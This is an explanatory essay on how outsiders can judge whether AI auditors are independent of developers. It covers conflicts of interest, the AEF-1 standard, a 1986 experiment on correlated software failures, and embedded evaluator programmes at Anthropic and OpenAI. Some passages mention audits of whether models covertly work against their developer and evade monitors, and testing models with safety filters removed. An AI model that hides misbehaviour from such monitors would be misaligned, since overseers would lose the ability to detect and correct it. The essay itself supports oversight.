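Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous behaviour, and developers and auditors compete to hire them. According to Fathom, a large company that needs an evaluator calls "one of the handful of recognized names". In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". Gyges also points out that METR works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

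An auditor's employee who may apply for a job at the developer next year has a reason to avoid offending it. This weakens managerial independence even if the developer gives the auditor no instructions. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, but these will further shrink the already small pool of people available to do audits.

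The shortage of specialists also affects technical independence. People who trained in the same places and read the same research may overlook the same problem, even if they are not trying to please anyone. IEEE's rule that a verifier must have had no part in development does not prevent this. An outsider should look for auditors who also bring in people from other fields, such as security or medicine. The best evidence of the problem is a 1980s experiment with student programmers.

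### Separate teams can make the same mistakes

Some engineers hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority answer is used. The case for this method depends on the versions failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail on one input in a million.

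*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Leveson later chaired the committee on the Space Shuttle's software. Working from one specification, students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to determine from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult any reference book but were told not to discuss the project with each other.

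Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used a different set for each program, because a shared set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

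The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. The researchers used each program's failure rate, *p*, to predict how often two or more should fail together by chance. The probability that none of the 27 fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

They calculated the probability that exactly one program fails, P₁, in a similar way. The probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fail. For a million inputs, this comes to about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but the experiment produced 1,255. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

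Chance cannot plausibly explain this gap. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. In one pair, a program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on every one of them. If the two had failed independently, they would have had fewer than one joint failure on average.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, although the students had not copied from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

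Technical independence is necessary for an AI audit but does not guarantee a fresh view. An auditor with its own staff and tools is less likely to overlook a fault out of loyalty, but it may still miss one because it thinks about the problem in the same way as the developer. An outsider should therefore ask what the auditor did differently from the developer. Two favourable audits are weaker evidence than they appear if the teams had similar training and used similar tests.

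The students were writing programs, whereas an auditor checks somebody else's work, so the comparison requires an inference. Knight and Leveson partly supported that inference in a later article. They cited a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together, and reasoned that people who write tests are likely to miss the same cases as people who write programs.

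### The dispute over the experiment

That later article was a response to critics. Algirdas Avizienis, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom exercise, with a six-page specification and too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to a UCLA study in which six teams wrote a flight control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

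In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers should have counted joint failures rather than identical faults, because two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also noted that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and dictated much of the design, which left less room for the programs to differ. They said their own students' programs had failed far less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates.

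The reply is one side's account of a bitter argument, and it quotes the critics to refute them. Its most persuasive point is that a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities also rejected the assumption of independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to the group that reached this result. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluding that experiments could not justify the assumption at all for software that must almost never fail.

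Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics supposed. They rejected the assumption that versions fail independently for one program, and did not say that extra versions were useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students, and found that failures were not independent but that extra versions still helped. The 48 programs that passed the initial tests had 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 predicted under independence. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 when three programs voted, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed.

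The same probably holds for audits. A second team is worth having even if it shares some of the first team's blind spots, as long as nobody multiplies the two teams' error rates to estimate the chance that both missed something.

### The financial audit as a model

Fathom calls financial auditing "perhaps the closest analogy" to independent AI assessment. In both cases, an outsider examines confidential information and gives an opinion that other people rely on. The United States built the institutions that support financial auditing over decades, often after scandals. These institutions include shared accounting principles, licences for accountants and, since the collapse of the energy company Enron, a board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI auditors.

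The analogy fits these institutions well but fits the audit work poorly. An accountant checks a fixed set of books against agreed principles, whereas an AI auditor examines a changing system against criteria that it often has to work out with the client. Fathom also notes that AI assessment has no equivalent of accountancy's detailed rules on independence. An AI company that says it has passed an "audit" may therefore gain credibility from accountancy even though its auditor does not have to follow that profession's rules.

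Accountancy is most useful to outsiders as a standard for judging conflicts of interest. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted, and that the same concern extends to the managers who control the accountant's career. He thinks this standard would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. He suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts. Such a review would be stronger evidence than METR's own disclosures, especially if the firm published the records behind its conclusion.

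### The bank supervisor as a model

In September, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and those supervisors do have similar access. Both see daily work as it happens, which suits a changing product better than an annual review of the accounts.

But a bank supervisor seeks to make the bank act in the interest of society, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). That requires authority over the bank as well as the ability to see what it does.

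Gyges wrote his article in response to Amodei's comparison, and he answers the question in its title "No." He argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it and can throw out evaluators who fail to "play nice." A bank cannot throw out its supervisor. He adds that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. He also says that METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars.

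The point about authority is correct, and it is enough to make the analogy inaccurate as a description of the arrangement in September. Evaluators with no power to give orders can still be useful, though, because they can discover and publish serious problems. The number of staff limits how much METR can examine, but it is little evidence of whether METR is independent. Gyges also calls the comparison a "malicious lie" intended to sabotage regulation, but his evidence about METR's ties and powers does not establish what Amodei intended.

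Others objected to industry self-regulation more broadly. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether AI companies should be allowed to regulate themselves, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to go public.

Amodei has since proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. A law could stop a developer from ejecting its evaluators, which would answer Gyges's main objection. But evaluators would be comparable to bank supervisors only if the law also specified who appoints them, who pays them and what happens when a developer ignores their findings. Until then, outsiders should assume that embedded evaluators have unusually good access but are there only with the developer's permission.

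### What carries over from software assurance

Three of the older requirements do not depend on a specification, a stable product or readable code, and they apply to AI auditors with little change.

Auditors should not answer to the managers who want to release the model. Brundage and colleagues draw this lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX, where delegation had gone so far that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. An AI auditor could report to a committee of the developer's board that has no responsibility for the release schedule or, preferably, to a body outside the company. An outsider can ask for the name and position of the person who receives the audit report.

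Software verification and AI audits both need a budget outside the developer's control, but an AI audit's budget must also include computing time and access to the model. An auditor with enough money still cannot finish if the developer cuts off its access.

If the developer's managers reject a serious finding, the auditor needs to be able to take it to someone who can overrule them. At NASA, this can be the agency's safety chief, who is outside the project. Most AI developers have no equivalent. Their chief executive and board can overrule managers but are also responsible for the company's commercial success. The auditor therefore needs a written right to take the most serious findings to a public authority without the developer's permission.

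## Independence rules written for AI evaluators

The most detailed independence rules for AI auditors come from the auditors themselves. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, published AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. It is about 19 pages long, including a checklist for evaluators to complete. An auditor that claims to follow AEF-1 makes a more specific promise than one that only calls itself independent. The value of that promise depends on how the rules are worded and whether anyone verifies the checklist answers.

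### Who wrote AEF-1

Transluce, a US non-profit that builds tools for overseeing AI, founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the other founding members as METR, SecureBio, the research organisation RAND, Meridian Labs, the Collective Intelligence Project, Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, runs the institute. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, is the first author of AEF-1, and METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

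The organisations that the standard governs helped write it. American accountants also wrote their own standards for auditing listed companies until the Enron scandal. Evaluators know from experience how a developer can constrain an audit, but they also benefit from rules they already meet. An outsider should look most closely at the ties to developers that the forum's members have and the standard permits.

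*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* also says that the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models in the EU, endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. The endorsement gives the standard some outside support but does not oblige anyone to follow it.

### Control by the developer

AEF-1 calls the developer the "system provider". Under section 2.2, the provider must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator" (quoted in Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*).

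The AEF-1 sentence resembles managerial and financial independence in software assurance, but IEEE requires the budget to be outside the developer's control, whereas AEF-1 refers to control that the developer "did not exercise". If a developer could have cut an auditor's budget but left it alone because the findings were mild, the auditor would fail IEEE's test but pass AEF-1's on a literal reading.

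The sentence also doesn't forbid payment. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biosecurity risks and helped to develop AEF-1, asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no funding for other engagements. In every public report, it discloses which arrangement applied. It refuses any funding that depends on the results.

### Conflicts of interest

AEF-1 also requires the evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and to disclose relevant conflicts alongside each evaluation. The policy commits the evaluator in advance to a definition of a conflict, so a reader can check a report's disclosures against the policy and notice if something is missing. Transluce and SecureBio have both published such policies.

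The general rule in section 2.4 is that, for each evaluation, the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". More specific questions include one about shares in the evaluator held by another AI company and one about whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or its direct competitors.

An evaluator can answer the second question by looking at its payroll, and an outsider can sometimes check the answer against public staff profiles. The general rule is broader but depends on what the evaluator considers relevant. If the evaluator thinks a tie is harmless, the report may omit it, and readers will not know that anyone considered it.

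### Access, time and autonomy

An auditor with no conflicts of interest can still produce a worthless report if the developer gives it too little access. AEF-1 therefore sets conditions for the evaluation itself, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises. The evaluator needs at least open-ended query access to the model, and ideally access to its internals. It needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. It must also be free to decide the evaluation's scope and methods and how to present the results.

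Evaluators judge for themselves whether they had enough access, but the details they publish are easier to check than that judgement. SecureBio reports which model configurations it tested and how long it had access, and states publicly when access was insufficient. It also asks for versions of the model without safety filters, to find out what the model could do if someone bypassed them. A reader who knows that an auditor had five days and a filtered model can judge independently whether that was enough.

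AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues argue that it therefore does not address whether an evaluator could continue if the supplier of its models and computers objected. They examined documents from twelve African evaluation projects and from three joint tests run by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In the African projects, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. In a 2025 joint test, for instance, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the UK led the testing. Kenyan staff are credited as co-authors, but the records do not show that Kenya ran any model.

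The sample is small and includes no contracted audit of a frontier developer, but the method still gives outsiders a useful test. Adan and colleagues count a resource as the evaluator's own only if the provider cannot withdraw it at will, so a charitable grant qualifies and a provider's free credits qualify only in part. An auditor that relies on free use of the developer's model would fall short on this test even if all its AEF-1 answers were accurate.

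### Transparency and redaction

AEF-1 also covers openness about methods and results, subject to the protection of sensitive information. For example, under its rules, SecureBio sends its draft to the developer, which may identify confidential business information for redaction but cannot have a result redacted for being unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds biological details that could help an attacker, and states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

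METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why that last statement matters. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It had a right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the basis for the conclusions is missing, but they cannot tell whether it would have persuaded them.

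### Who uses AEF-1 and who checks the answers

The forum's September 2026 letter on embedded evaluators names three early adopters: Transluce in an evaluation of how models handle mental health, METR in its report on rogue deployments, and SecureBio in its published principles. All three are founding members of the forum. Their work shows that an evaluator can work under the standard, but provides little evidence about whether auditors who did not help write it will accept its terms.

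Evaluators complete the AEF-1 checklist themselves, with no inspector comparable to the oversight board for financial auditors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) finds an emerging consensus on the conditions evaluators need, but little discussion of the institutions that would ensure those conditions are met. Several US states have begun to register or license auditors, but completing the checklist does not bring an evaluator under any of those schemes.

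A completed checklist is therefore "declared" on the scale of evidence used here. A developer could raise some of the answers to "matched" by publishing its own answers to the same questions, including whether it paid the evaluator and what it could redact. This would take very little effort and would expose any contradiction between the two sets of answers.

A checklist of yes-or-no questions about control also captures pressure on the evaluator badly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had better terms than earlier engagements, because the four participating companies had no right to approve the public report. But METR let each company withdraw silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR also said that needing good working relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions, including which redactions it contested. It left out some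 unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour counts in its favour.

### The charge that AEF-1 ignores established practice

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher, thinks the forum's members reinvented conflict-of-interest rules badly. In November 2026, he wrote a critical post describing their ties to the AI industry through donors and former employees. People involved in the project replied by directing him to AEF-1, and he answered with a second critical post on 3 December.

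Bak-Coleman compares AEF-1 with the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which is about a page long. AEF-1 is far longer, but he finds that it doesn't engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest. He counts 39 references, nearly all about AI, and says around a third are to the authors' own work. He calls AEF-1 "Swiss cheese" and describes gaps concerning past and future jobs, competitors, donors, personal relationships and access to future models.

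The comparison of length is unfair because the medical policy does not have to cover computing power, model access or testing time. A list of references is also weak evidence that a rule works. His examples are more persuasive. Medical journals decided long ago that a financial tie can matter after it ends, and AEF-1 could have borrowed their rules on this point instead of asking only about simultaneous employment.

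The general rule in section 2.4 partly addresses Bak-Coleman's criticism. An evaluator who had recently left the developer, or had a job offer from it, would ordinarily be considered to have a "potential" conflict, whether or not the checklist asks about it. Bak-Coleman says only that no specific prompt would catch such cases. But people tend to answer only the questions on a form, so the missing prompts are a weakness. Better prompts would not solve the problem of verifying the answers, because medical journals also rely largely on what authors choose to declare.

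### The open letter on embedded evaluators

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter setting out terms for them. More than 100 people signed it at first, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Transluce later counted more than 200. Brundage, Stosz and a member of METR's policy staff also signed. The letter, AEF-1 and *Frontier AI Auditing* thus come from overlapping groups of people, and their agreement does not amount to three separate opinions.

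The letter addresses five conditions to developers. The first is that evaluators should be "meaningfully independent". A frontier AI company should not own or govern them or have other significant commercial business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on their findings. Evaluators should also keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest.

The condition on other business is easy to test because companies often announce commercial deals. For example, Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators, so a reader can search for other contracts between the two.

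The second condition is that a developer should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the developer's employees. This helps address Knight and Leveson's finding that separate teams can make the same mistakes. It also gives outsiders evidence that a single auditor cannot provide, since two auditors who saw the same material and disagreed probably did not both soften their findings.

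Under the third condition, openness, evaluators should have prompt, unfiltered contact with the developer's board, and non-disclosure agreements should be narrow. Redactions should be time-limited and protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. "Intellectual property" could still cover a lot. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's October assessment removed confidential information that could speed up other developers, and a developer might justify redacting almost any technical detail on that ground.

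The fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and requires funding that they can be confident will continue after an unflattering report. The fifth would give them the same access as the developer's own senior risk assessors, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties. They should also be able to talk candidly with staff one to one.

Kalkar and colleagues warn that embedding normalizes evaluation on developers' terms and leaves the field open to industry capture. One of them, Rumman Chowdhury, nevertheless signed the letter. The two positions are compatible, since the letter describes embedding as a complement to broader outside oversight. The letter also acknowledges that "far more work will be necessary" and calls for conditions of this kind to be codified and enforced. Until they are, a developer that ignores the letter risks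 only criticism.

### Rules from developers, researchers and the EU

Developers have begun to set their own criteria. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The ban on equity is clear, and stricter than a duty to disclose. Operational independence is harder to interpret, because every auditor of an unreleased model depends on the developer for access. Anthropic must mean something narrower, and would need to define it before anyone could check whether an evaluator meets the criterion.

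The table compares AEF-1 with the letter, with one auditor's rules and with one developer's.

| Text | Ownership | Payment | Editorial control | Staff conflicts | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Developer did not exercise organisational control | Developer did not exercise financial control | Evaluator decides how to present results | Evaluator discloses relevant conflicts, including current jobs with the developer or a direct competitor | Evaluator completes a checklist |
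| Open letter (AI Evaluator Forum) | No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator | No payment contingent on findings, and no other significant business | Evaluator has full control, subject to limited redaction | Evaluator discloses and mitigates conflicts | None yet, though the signatories call for it |
| Auditor's own rules (SecureBio) | No developer controls its research or assessments | Some developers cover costs, with disclosure and no link to results | SecureBio controls its own reports, and developers may identify confidential information | Disclosure under a published policy | SecureBio applies the rules and promises a dated log of changes |
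| Developer's own rules (Anthropic) | Evaluator should not depend on the developer operationally | Evaluator should not depend on the developer financially | METR publishes its results, with redactions by Anthropic | Evaluators should hold no equity in the developer | Anthropic applies the criteria itself |

Two recommendations in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published a month after AEF-1, would close two of the gaps if they were adopted. Waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors would cover past and future jobs as well as current ones. An oversight board for AI auditors would make someone responsible for checking what auditors declare.

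The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, has more legal weight. A developer that signs it agrees to have qualified independent external evaluators test its riskiest models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the developer searched early for evaluators and could not appoint any. The code's required qualifications are expertise, information security and a promise to protect confidential information. These help exclude incompetent or careless evaluators, but a skilled and discreet evaluator can still be too close to the developer. The AI Office has since held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

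Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, on which it is based, is binding and lets the Commission demand information from developers and fine them. Signatories must also explain to the AI Office why they chose a particular evaluator. The Office could therefore check a claim of independence against the underlying records, which neither the forum nor a journalist can demand.

### The White House accord

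On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes it more bluntly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).

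Anthropic, one of the signatories, describes the pledge on auditing as a promise to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". As described, the pledge doesn't specify who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see or whether it may publish, and it sets no test of independence. A company could keep the pledge by hiring any outside firm that both parties would call independent, including one that would fail AEF-1. Anthropic's own criteria, published two weeks later, are more specific, but they bind only Anthropic. An outsider who reads that a developer "complies with the accord" learns that it has an external auditor, but should still ask which independence rules that auditor follows.

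### Which rules an outsider can test

Anyone can check whether an auditor has followed the rules that require published documents, such as a conflict-of-interest policy, a completed checklist, a statement about redactions, and a report that appears on the auditor's own website as well as in the developer's system card. These checks take about an hour, and an auditor has no good excuse for failing them, since it controls most of the documents.

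Rules on ownership, other commercial business and current employment take more work to check. One clear contradiction in a company register, a US non-profit's annual filing, a press release or a staff profile is enough to disprove an auditor's answer. Finding no contradiction is much weaker evidence that the answer is true, because private shareholdings and small consulting contracts seldom appear in public sources.

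The remaining rules require only a declaration. Outsiders cannot observe whether a developer refrained from exercising control, whether the auditor chose its methods freely, or whether anyone hinted at a future contract. They also cannot check whether payment depends on the findings while the contract is secret.

Some of these rules would be testable if they were reworded to describe the terms of the contract instead of the developer's conduct. Confirming that "the developer did not exercise financial control" would take emails, payment records and interviews. If the rule instead said "the developer has no power to reduce or end the funding before the report is published", an auditor could publish that clause of the contract, with the price and technical details removed, and a reader could check it quickly.

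## Checking who chooses the auditor, the scope and the access

A developer can get a favorable audit without altering the report by picking a friendly auditor, limiting the audit to questions unlikely to expose a problem, or withholding records that would show one. Before reading the findings, an outsider should find out who made these choices and whether the auditor could challenge them.

| What to find out | Public document that could answer it | What to look for |
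|---|---|---|
| Who selected the auditor | The developer's announcement, system card or safety policy | The person or body that made the choice, and the reasons |
| Who approved its staff | The auditor's own statement of terms | The grounds on which the developer may turn someone down, and whether it has done so |
| Who set the questions | The scope section of the report, or a plan the auditor registered before starting | Who chose the models, training runs or documents |
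| What access the auditor requested, and what the developer refused | The auditor's report | A list of requests with the developer's answers |
| Who can end the arrangement | The contract, or a published extract from it | The notice period, the permitted reasons, and what happens to unfinished findings |

Most of these documents are one party's own statements, so an answer that appears in only one of them is "declared". Comparing the developer's announcement with the auditor's helps, because a term that appears in only one is worth asking about. The contract would answer the questions in several rows, but it is rarely public.

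The developer usually selects the auditor, so it matters whether anyone else had a say. In April 2026 Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for matching safeguards to a model's abilities. According to Signal and Syntax (2026), the update gave the company's independent governance body a bigger role in external review. That role might not include picking the reviewer, so a reader should check the policy for who makes the final choice. An outsider can also ask other auditors whether the developer approached them, which takes only a few calls because the field has so few recognised auditors.

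A developer can accurately name its auditors and the model versions they received without showing how long they had to test them. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI listed the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. It said assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final launch candidates. However, METR expressed concern about the limited time it got with o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI rejected the suggestion that it was compromising on safety.

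### Anthropic and METR

In September Amodei promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and named METR as a possible example. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had started to receive it. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace and can reach internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (the risks of a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), according to the announcement as quoted in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

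Anthropic made the selection. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Its published criteria, which include expertise and independence, limit its choice, but Anthropic still decides who meets them. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) presents Accenture's experience in helping businesses and governments deploy AI as an advantage. That work also means that part of Accenture's business depends on customers trusting AI.

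An outsider should ask whether Anthropic can refuse a particular METR employee and whether it has done so, because a company that issues the laptops and badges can keep someone out.

The questions and the access have varied a great deal between METR's engagements with Anthropic, even within 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI automating research and development. METR had access to some non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey of how people used the model, with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but based this on other evidence.

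On 20 October, METR published Jurkovic and colleagues' review of a different section. It came out five days after Anthropic announced the new access, but a note at the top makes clear that it was not the embedded team's work. The reviewers had agreed to the work earlier, on older terms, and relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. They call their review "relatively lightweight".

The third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 5 November. It followed a high-access assessment in which Anthropic shared a private version of the August risk report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold, a conclusion Anthropic had not accepted in its report.

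These reviews show that "METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report" can describe very different amounts of work. They do not prove that more access produces tougher findings, since METR's findings were already tough in May, when it had less access. All three reviews started from a document that Anthropic wrote, which gave the company a strong influence over the questions. In November METR also published its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, so readers could compare the company's account with one that METR had built from other evidence.

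It is less clear who can end the arrangement. The word "ongoing" expresses an intention but sets no minimum term or notice period. As Gyges objected, Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes, and nobody has pointed to a law that would prevent it. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to have a proposal ready by 15 December 2026 on how governments could fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence. One test of the proposal will be whether it limits a developer's power to remove the evaluators.

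### OpenAI and its four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The announcement has sections on scoping, dispute resolution, conversations with employees and conflicts of interest, so outsiders can compare it with what the auditors say.

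*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length OpenAI's description of each auditor's task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the auditors' accounts. In the table, reinforcement learning means training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training.

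| Auditor | Main question | Announced access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | What can the inside of a model reveal about problems in training? | Its own researchers and software, working mainly for an audience of OpenAI researchers |
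| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records for that one run |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests of alignment work? | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests |

OpenAI has described its earlier outside testing, going back to GPT-4, as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods to reach a claim about a particular capability. METR's new assignment is similar. METR sets its own priorities within the selected run and the agreed access, but it cannot follow a problem into another run.

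Choosing the largest run is a fairly good rule because the parties can fix it in advance, which leaves OpenAI less room to steer METR towards a run it knows to be clean. METR still needs to know which run was the largest, and NASA's verifiers needed a complete list of projects for the same reason. An outsider should ask whether METR saw a list of OpenAI's training runs or took the company's word for which was largest.

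Transluce's embedded staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but a developer applying them itself could also use them to keep out a harsh critic. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, which would provide the information needed for the fourth row of the checklist.

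Goodfire's role looks least like an audit. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the role resembles contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but an auditor that helps debug a training run would face a self-review threat if it later had to judge the result.

### What Altman promised and what OpenAI granted

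Altman promised employee-like access in September. Two months later, Transluce stated that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". This is the best single piece of evidence about the access, because Transluce knows the terms and has no obvious reason to play down its own project.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research may hold substantive conversations only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must bring in OpenAI first. An employee who wants to report a problem privately would probably hesitate to do so under these rules.

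Until OpenAI fired him in October, Tomek Korbak was its technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September post "an awkward overpromise" and objected that auditors should not be "hired to do a specific job". Korbak's dispute with the company is a reason to check his claims against other sources. Transluce's statement and Apollo's terms support his claims about access, though neither shows what OpenAI intended.

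OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, argued that the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims being tested.

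The reply that standards are lacking is true, and Anthropic said the same in September when it announced its work with Accenture. But it does not explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised, and the AI Evaluator Forum had published suggested conditions two months earlier. Ahmad argues more convincingly that an auditor with one well-chosen question and the right records may learn more about that question than a visitor with unrestricted access. However, OpenAI agreed the boundaries before anyone outside knew where the problems were. Employees are useful because they can point out questions the auditor had not thought to ask.

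Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of auditors, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's commitment, which asks for much more.

On the public record, Anthropic has come much closer to what it promised. But both companies chose their own auditors, and the most important evidence about access in both programmes comes from the parties themselves. Without a published contract, no claim about the terms can be rated higher than "matched".

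### When a developer turns down a government

A developer can refuse access even to a government institute. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The Financial Times first reported the refusal, and *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) gives the background.

Anthropic had worked closely with government researchers. A year earlier, it had described giving them models at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information. Their findings had led it to change its defences.

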